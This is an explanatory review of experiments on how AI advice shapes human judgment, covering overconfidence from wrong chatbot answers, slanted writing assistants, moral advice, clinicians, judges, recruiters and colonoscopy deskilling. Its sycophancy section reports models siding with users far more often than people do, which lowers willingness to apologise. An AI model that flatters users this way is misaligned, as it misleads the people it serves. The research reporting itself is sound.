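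In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) varied when people could consult ChatGPT. They gave 130 people the bat-and-ball puzzle and the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. People working alone got 33.0% right, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 48.8% right. A third group could answer before they had access to ChatGPT and again once they had it. They got 38.5% right on their first answers and 66.7% on their final answers.

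One explanation is that people who have already answered notice when the AI disagrees with them and stop to work out why. But the people who could answer first also opened about twice as many of ChatGPT's prepared replies, an average of 1.33 compared with 0.63 in the group that had it from the start. The replies were always correct, so seeing more of them would improve people's scores even if they thought no harder. If the replies had been wrong, seeing more of them could have lowered scores. The result therefore only modestly supports interfaces that delay advice.

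### Deciding that one knows enough

People stop looking things up and weighing them when they decide they know enough to answer. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues studied that decision in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six film questions and could decline to answer any of them. The first experiment was flawed because the live AI failed to reply to about a tenth of requests. The researchers repeated it with 310 people, using wrong answers saved from the same AI. Access to these answers still cut the share of declined questions from 44% to 3%.

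The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything for saying "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
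|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, with confidence ratings (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Seeing the AI's answers led people to answer wrongly both when they would otherwise have said "I don't know" and when they would have been right. In the last experiment, when nothing was at stake, people without AI declined 35 of every 100 questions, got 27 right and got 38 wrong. People who saw the AI's answers declined 1, got 7 right and got 92 wrong. Of the 54 additional wrong answers, 34 replaced an "I don't know" and 20 replaced a correct answer.

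People declined to answer least often in the experiment that asked them to rate their confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating had encouraged guessing, and dropped it from the later experiments. Asking people how sure they are may change whether they answer, which makes it hard to measure both confidence and willingness to answer.

Those ratings are the only direct evidence on confidence from the five experiments. When nothing was at stake, average confidence was about two and a half times as high with AI access as without it. When money was at stake, AI access nearly doubled average confidence, from 37.7 to 73.5 out of 100. Shaw and Nave also found that people were more confident when they used a chatbot that was often wrong, though the increase was much smaller.

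High confidence could explain why people with AI almost stopped declining to answer. If a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one costs 10 cents, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. On average, people with AI access put their chance well above that, so answering made sense by their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. However, they rated their confidence after answering, and committing to an answer may have made them feel surer.

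### What money changed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that AI access would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments. Money raised the share of declined questions by similar amounts with and without AI, and the large gap between the two groups remained.

Having money at stake made people use the AI less. When they had to request its advice, they did so for an average of 4.93 of the six questions in one experiment, compared with 5.44 without money at stake, and for 4.53 compared with 5.27 in the other. The share of right answers among people with AI rose by five to seven percentage points. The advice was the same whether or not money was at stake, so the improvement probably came from people relying on it less. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI access had reduced people's willingness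 to use their own judgment, not their ability to use it.

Even so, people with AI did badly on the bets. In the last experiment, they lost about 6.5 cents per question, judging by the percentages, compared with 0.7 cents for people without AI. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. The sums were small, and larger ones might have had more effect.

### Why confidence rises

*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) proposes one explanation for misplaced certainty, which it calls "artificial confidence". It suggests that people ask leading questions of a chatbot that tends to agree with them, then take its agreement as independent support for what they already thought. If Ruth asks "Isn't the hospital job safer?" and the chatbot says yes, she may feel surer without having learned anything. The review reports no new data and has not been peer-reviewed.

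The film experiments show that confidence can rise without such flattery, since everyone got the same questions and the AI did not know what a participant already believed. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may trust the AI, that they may find it easier to commit to an answer already in front of them, or that a fluent answer may suppress the doubt that would normally make them pause. They also cite older research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. The film experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

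Capraro, one of the researchers, told IBM's online magazine, Think, that participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether", but the experiments don't quite establish that. Participants did not give an answer before seeing the AI's, so nobody knows which of them had their own answer to weigh against it. The researchers also did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere.

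### What questions that the AI gets wrong can show

The AI's answers to the film questions were nearly always wrong, so the extra answers people gave cannot have come from knowing more. The experiments show that having an answer available, even a bad one, can be enough to stop people from admitting they don't know.

The participants may still have been reasonable to trust the AI, because they did not know that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. Someone who had asked chatbots about films for years, and usually got good answers, might sensibly have expected another. Ruth was in a similar position when she followed a chatbot that she knew was right 80% of the time, except that the film participants' expectations were badly wrong.

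The amount of harm also depends on the model. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, partly because it was easy to build into their survey. If participants had used one of the stronger models and trusted it just as much, many would have done better than people working alone. The harm would then have been limited to questions the model got wrong, such as one about a character's car that all three leading models the researchers tried answered incorrectly. On those questions, people would have had little reason to suspect an error.

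## Can writing help and conversation with an AI shift a person's opinions and moral judgments?

The film questions had right answers, so researchers could count the errors that AI advice caused. But many questions people deliberate about have no right answer. Suppose Ruth joins an online discussion about whether people should move away from their ageing parents for work. She types "I think people who move away" and pauses, and a writing assistant offers "deserve to build lives of their own". Researchers can still test whether people who get such suggestions end up with different opinions from people who don't.

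### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues began this line of research with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second. For about half of the people with an assistant, hidden instructions made it argue that social media is good for society, and for the rest, that it is bad.

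The researchers estimated that people who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. Convenience explains some of this effect, because people who finished in under 160 seconds leaned furthest towards the assistant's view. But those who took four to six minutes also leaned that way, and people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

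The slant also affected the opinions people reported. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of people who had written alone. Both assistants shifted opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 58th. Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants what they had believed before the task. Those answers had shifted slightly too, so people may not have realised that they had changed their minds.

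Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

In March 2026, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published two larger experiments, with more than 2,500 people and more divisive topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the AI's position than people who didn't. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

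Warning people about the AI's bias did not help. Naaman told Scientific American, in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, that the researchers had told some people about the bias beforehand and others afterwards, and both groups' attitudes still shifted. Skitka's warnings to students about the flight aid, by contrast, had partly helped.

Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views. Reading the assistant's arguments can't be the whole explanation, because PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the assistant had more influence than a static list of arguments. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that writing itself may matter, because people partly work out what they think from what they say. They also noticed that participants leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence.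 If its arguments had been gradually persuading participants, they would have moved further as they wrote.

These experiments used strongly slanted assistants. In the 2023 study, raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. An ordinary writing assistant may lean much less, or in different directions on different topics.

### Advice on moral dilemmas

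In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 people, who had to judge a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a person can divert a runaway trolley that would kill five people onto a track where it would kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger in front of it.

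The advice influenced judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it changed which answer the majority gave. It had about the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read, which means many participants must have been mistaken about its influence.

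Krügel and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT threatens to corrupt people's moral judgment. Changing one's mind about a hard dilemma after reading an argument is not in itself corruption, but it is worrying that chance decided which argument people read, because two people with the same question could come away with opposite convictions. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the analysis included only the 767 people who could correctly say what the advice was and who had given it, and they probably paid more attention to it than the others did.

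People don't seem to need an argument to be influenced by moral advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) used the bridge dilemma again but removed the reasons from some of the advice, and that advice still influenced people. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Landes and colleagues, in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Perhaps people supply their own reasons when they get none, but notice when the reasons they are given are bad.

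Human advisers can have similar effects. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did, though some decisions rooted in negative emotions did not change. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, the median judgment moved one point on a five-point scale towards minimising deaths after an adviser recommended doing so, about the same shift with a robot as with a human. An AI differs from a human adviser mainly in its reach, since one model can give the same slanted advice to millions of people.

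### Do the changes last?

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's moral influence outlasts the conversation. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

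The researchers used a method called process dissociation to measure the two moral inclinations separately. It compares dilemmas in which causing harm would do more good overall with dilemmas in which it would not. Suppose someone rejects harm in 40% of the first kind and 80% of the second. The standard calculation is:

utilitarian inclination = 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40

deontological inclination = 0.40 / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.67

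The first figure measures how much the consequences change the person's answer. The second estimates how often the person rejects harm when the consequences don't determine the answer.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the first difference had shrunk by about 40%, to 0.53, and the second by about a quarter, to 0.73, although Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as only slight.

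The remaining effect is still large for a single session. But it may be partly due to memory, because people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and could have repeated answers they remembered giving. A second study found that the chatbots also changed how people evaluated social and political policies, which memory of the dilemmas can't easily explain.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgments did not fade over two weeks. On a nine-point scale, 53 participants rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five. Among people who returned for the follow-up, the high ratings averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 after it and 6.8 two weeks later.

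Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, so drift could explain the change. The acts people discussed with a neutral chatbot are an imperfect comparison, because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a chatbot that sometimes pushed ratings away from the middle would have been a better test. The change also didn't reliably extend to how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

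### Chatbots that take the user's side

An AI can also influence people by agreeing with them. Suppose Ruth tells her brother that looking after their parents is his job now, and hangs up on him. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which replies that she was right to set a boundary. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is in AI models. In response to general requests for advice, the 11 models they tested endorsed what users had done 47% more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 Reddit forum posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

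Two experiments then tested how such responses affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read an AI response that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

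After the live conversations, people whose chatbot approved rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The differences were larger in the imagined quarrels, at about 2 and 1.5 points. The approving chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain these differences.

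In both experiments, people rated the approving chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also trusted it more, and called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as others said this of the disapproving one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the research in *Science*, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The Decoder reports that neither a neutral tone nor telling people that the response came from an AI reduced the effect.

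These experiments compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, and had no group without an AI response. The approving chatbot might have talked Ruth out of an apology she would otherwise have made, or the disapproving one might have talked her into an apology she would not have made. Either would produce a gap between the groups, so the results can't show how much harm the approving chatbot did compared with no chatbot.

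In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or, for comparison, didn't, and then chose. The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

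Their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with not talking to an AI. Only 10% of 249 experts had predicted a narrowing that large, and 82% had predicted a widening. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the narrowing mostly disappeared, but the gap did not become clearly wider than without AI.

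Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. People who used it did become somewhat more accurate on tasks with right answers, by 0.12 standard deviations. On tasks without right answers, a narrower gap between people is not necessarily an improvement. If a generous person and a selfish one both end up giving half their money to a stranger, at least one of them may have moved away from what they wanted.

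Both sets of results may be right. In the economic tasks, the chatbot had a full description of the problem and could raise points the user had missed. When someone asks about a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, and the user has an interest in being in the right. Conlon and Schwardmann's results should reassure Ruth more about using a chatbot to choose investments than about using one to decide whether to ring her brother.

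Their participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) helps explain the difference. Its participants gave an "objective" chatbot lower ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust than an ordinary one, but their ratings of the ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from those of two versions that were more sycophantic. So people may dislike a chatbot that withholds approval without wanting more flattery than an ordinary chatbot already gives them.

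### Deliberate and unintended influence

Most of the large effects came from AI that researchers had instructed to favor one side. The studies also used different comparison groups, so the results below can't be compared directly.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Comparison | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Suggested text for one side | Writing without AI | About 0.2 standard deviations towards the AI's side |
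| Lyu and colleagues, first study | Argued for one moral theory | AI arguing for the other theory | 0.90 to 0.98 standard deviations at first, 0.53 to 0.73 after two weeks |
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Approved of the user's actions | AI that disapproved | About 1 point out of 7 in feeling right |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gave ordinary advice | No AI | 0.22 standard deviations away from people's first leanings |

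The few studies of ordinary chatbots suggest that their unintended influence is usually smaller than that of deliberate persuasion. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised political issues, in which standard models had no effect on people's attitudes. Versions told to be sycophantic, or to challenge the user, sometimes changed those attitudes. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) found in *DeliberationBench* that ordinary conversations about policy shifted views, but modestly compared with the shifts Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) produced with models told to persuade.

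How firmly people already hold a view probably also matters. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because people were not too entrenched to discuss it, and opinions on the polarised issues in Rathje's experiment were harder to shift. But the death-penalty essays show that a slanted assistant can have some effect on divisive questions too.

Deliberate persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which personalised conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. An auditor therefore can't tell from the size of a shift whether the influence was harmful.

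### When bias feeds back

Small influences could grow if people and AI systems keep learning from each other. Glickman and Sharot tested part of this process in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether arrays of 12 faces were, on the whole, more sad or more happy. An algorithm trained on the judgments of earlier participants, who called the arrays sad slightly too often, exaggerated their bias.

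New participants first did 150 trials alone. They began with a small bias towards "sad", which disappeared with practice. They then did 300 trials in which they gave an answer, saw the algorithm's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer on 32.7% of the trials where the algorithm gave a different one, and almost never when it gave the same one. Working with the biased algorithm made them more biased.

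A simple calculation shows how this could build up. Suppose people call an array sad 3 percentage points too often, and an AI trained on their answers doubles the bias to 6 points. If people then switch on a third of the trials where the AI disagrees, their final answers move a third of the way towards the AI's, which gives them a bias of 4 points. If developers train the next AI on those answers and the same thing happens, the bias rises to about 5.3 points. In general, with b for people's bias, k for the factor by which the AI multiplies it, and w for the share of disagreements on which people switch:

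new bias = b × (1 + w(k − 1))

The bias grows in each round if k is above 1. If the AI is less biased than the people it learned from, k is below 1 and the same process reduces their bias.

This assumes that developers train new models on judgments that earlier models have influenced. Cheng and colleagues describe a more direct way that sycophancy could increase. Developers already train models partly on users' ratings, so if users give higher ratings to a chatbot that takes their side, training could make later models take their side more often. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a trend toward more sycophancy across 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear sign of one.

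## Do professionals decide better with AI advice, and can they still decide well without it?

Most people in the experiments so far were answering questions outside their own field. A radiologist or a judge has training, years of practice and often information that the AI lacks, so professionals might be better at telling good advice from bad.

Whether they decide "better" with AI depends on the comparison. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly, an AI working alone gets 90 right, and the doctor gets 80 right with the AI's help. The AI has improved the doctor's decisions, but the patients would have done better with the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, therefore keep two measures apart:

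human augmentation = combination − person alone

human–AI synergy = combination − whichever does better alone, the person or the AI

In this example, augmentation is +10 and synergy is −10. Other researchers call positive synergy complementarity.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

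Synergy averaged −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the 34 results for creative tasks were too few to show that the gain was real. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

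Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. Synergy averaged +0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI and −0.54 when the AI outperformed them. Cabrera and colleagues got both results with the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than if they had accepted all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, though they did not test this.

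If that pattern holds, stronger models should help professionals more because they give better advice, but synergy should become rarer because a better AI is harder to improve on. The experiments don't show that hospitals should replace doctors with AI, since they measured only a few outcomes, such as accuracy, on tasks that researchers chose. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is little use for predicting the effect in any particular job.

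Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the meta-analysis's average is too pessimistic. They found that only 10 of its 74 papers included a condition in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice. Synergy averaged +0.30 when people saw the AI's explanations and were told the right answers, though the margin of error included zero. It averaged −0.31 when they saw explanations but got no feedback.

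None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain this gap. But the gap fits what Jones and colleagues found when they did vary feedback, and what Chen and colleagues found about explanations that make people defer. It also raises a problem for professionals, who often get feedback late or not at all. A radiologist may not hear about a cancer she missed until a year or two later, and a judge who keeps someone in jail never learns what that person would have done if released.

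### Doctors with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written descriptions of difficult cases. Half could use only conventional resources, such as medical websites, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored their reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% when it was given the cases without a physician.

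The physicians therefore gained little or nothing from access to a system that did much better than they did. Goh and colleagues suggested several reasons, including that physicians prompted the system poorly and tended to dismiss correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test any of them in the trial. The comparison also somewhat favours the AI, because a written case already contains the relevant facts, while with a real patient someone has to find out which facts are relevant.

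Later trials were more encouraging. *From Tool to Teammate* proposed that poor interaction between clinicians and the AI probably explained the earlier results, and tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. Clinicians who worked with it scored higher than those with conventional resources, but not higher than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about what to do next for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored over six points higher than those without it. Answers that included more considerations may have scored higher under the rubrics, and a chatbot makes such answers easy to write.

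These trials all used GPT-4, which newer models outperform. The performance gap between AI alone and doctors with AI may have widened since, unless doctors have also become better at using chatbots.

In another trial, researchers planted errors in a chatbot's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 44 physicians worked through six cases after a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half of them, chosen at random, received chatbot suggestions that contained serious errors in three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, so the course did not fully protect them. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

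### Doctors reading images

AI has a better record when it points to something a doctor can check. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, while their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so radiologists did not find the extra cancers by missing others. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

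Sánchez proposes that ease of checking explains the difference between the mammogram and diagnosis results. A radiologist can look at the spot the AI marked and judge it for herself in seconds. To check a chatbot's diagnosis, a physician has to do much the same reasoning as she would to reach her own. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and the management trial shows that AI can help with open-ended questions too.

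The Swedish trial shows that AI-supported screening works well as a whole. Dratsch and colleagues tested what radiologists do when the AI is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how likely cancer is. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

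| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The difference in accuracy between ratings made with right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm from wrong ones, because it also includes the help from right ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of AI systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

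In a smaller experiment, ten breast-screening radiologists from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error when their flight aid gave no alert. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the radiology test, so the size of the drop in detection can't be generalized to ordinary screening either.

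*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays better when they saw the patient's clinical history, but on average not when they saw an AI's predictions. The study varied whether they saw each, and compared their probability estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. It found a more complicated problem than the excessive trust suggested by the results above.

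The radiologists made two mistakes with opposite effects. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent when both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts out thinking that pneumonia is as likely as not. A shadow on the X-ray raises her odds to 4 to 1 in favour, and the AI's prediction is also 4 to 1. If the two were independent, she should multiply them to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and her odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

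Radiologists need to know when the AI has detected something they have not, so telling them to trust it more, or less, would not solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, rather than both.

### Judges with risk scores

When police arrest someone in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether to release the person before trial or to require cash bail, which is money they must put up to go free. The Public Safety Assessment is a formula that scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. It is much simpler than a chatbot, but it has been tested in a randomised trial with real judges and defendants, which is rare in this field. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the trial, which randomised whether the judge saw the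 score, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

The analysis has to account for missing information, because researchers can see whether someone commits a crime only if that person is released. When a judge sets bail and the person stays in jail, nobody knows whether bail was necessary.

Randomisation gets around this. Suppose a judge without the score releases 70 of 100 people without bail, and 14 of them commit a crime while 56 do not. With the score, in another 100 cases, the judge releases 73 people, of whom 15 commit a crime and 58 do not. Chance made the two groups alike, so each should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If the judge released two more of them, then two fewer of them faced unnecessary bail. In general:

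change in wrong decisions = change in harmful releases − change in harmless releases

Here the difference is 1 − 2 = −1, or one fewer wrong decision per 100 cases. Calculating it doesn't require knowing which of the people facing bail were harmless. But it treats an unnecessary bail order as being as bad as a crime by someone the judge released, which many people would dispute.

In the real trial, the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's, and so would a large language model's. According to the meta-analysis, a combination should do well when the human is better than the algorithm, as the judge was here. Perhaps the score added little to what the judge already knew, or the judge mostly ignored it.

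*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) argues for changing what the tools predict. A risk score estimates how likely someone is to cause harm, but a judge also needs to know how much difference the decision would make. Someone may be high-risk but behave the same way with or without bail. The paper applies this idea to a second randomised trial, in Utah, and uses the written police statements that accompany an arrest as well as the facts that go into the score. It also warns that a defendant the judge releases may stay in jail for another reason, such as an immigration case.

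### Recruiters with a biased assistant

Judges barely responded to their algorithm, but people screening job applicants followed theirs closely. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts, Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between candidates for a range of jobs, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace AI, people selected candidates from different groups at equal rates without AI, but chose the candidates a biased AI favoured up to 90% of the time.

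That 90% is the top of the range, not the average. The researchers recruited members of the public online, and professional recruiters might be more careful, or more used to relying on software. The design also made the recommendations easy to follow. When two candidates are about equally qualified, a person has little reason to prefer either, so even a weak recommendation can tip the choice. A judge with a detailed file on a defendant has more information to weigh against a score.

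But real recruiters often choose between similar candidates, and the result is a serious problem for anyone who counts on human review to catch an AI's bias. These participants showed no racial preference of their own, yet their choices reproduced the AI's. Each candidate they picked was qualified, so no single choice would have looked wrong, and the bias shows up only across many decisions. It is also plausible that a real assistant would have such a bias. *BiasLab* cites earlier work by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models screening CVs favoured names associated with White people in 85% of cases.

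### Taking the AI away

Professionals who get used to working with an AI may do worse without it. Researchers call this deskilling. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of endoscopists' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

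Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations in the three months before the detector arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

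Nobody randomly assigned endoscopists to use AI, so other changes at the same time could have affected their detection rate. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics filled the gap with people from their waiting lists. The clinics carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that heavier workloads and tiredness could have lowered the detection rate.

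The patients changed too. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the records don't show. That would have lowered detection both with and without AI. In the second period, endoscopists using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. The data also fit the explanation that Budzyń and colleagues suggest, which is that the endoscopists had become less vigilant and the AI only partly made up for it.

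Some of the fall may also be a statistical effect, because unusually high figures tend to be lower when measured again. The clinic with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest drop, about 12 points. The endoscopists found about the same number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) per examination as before. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called it "hypothesis-generating".

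### Larger colonoscopy studies

Two larger studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

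| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before first using it. For the experienced group, the margin of error rules out a relative drop as large as the one in the Polish study.

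This was not a randomised trial either. The inexperienced endoscopists were learning throughout the average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven did at most 25 examinations each in the last phase. If the Polish endoscopists had mostly stopped finding very small growths, a measure that excludes polyps under five millimetres would not have detected the change.

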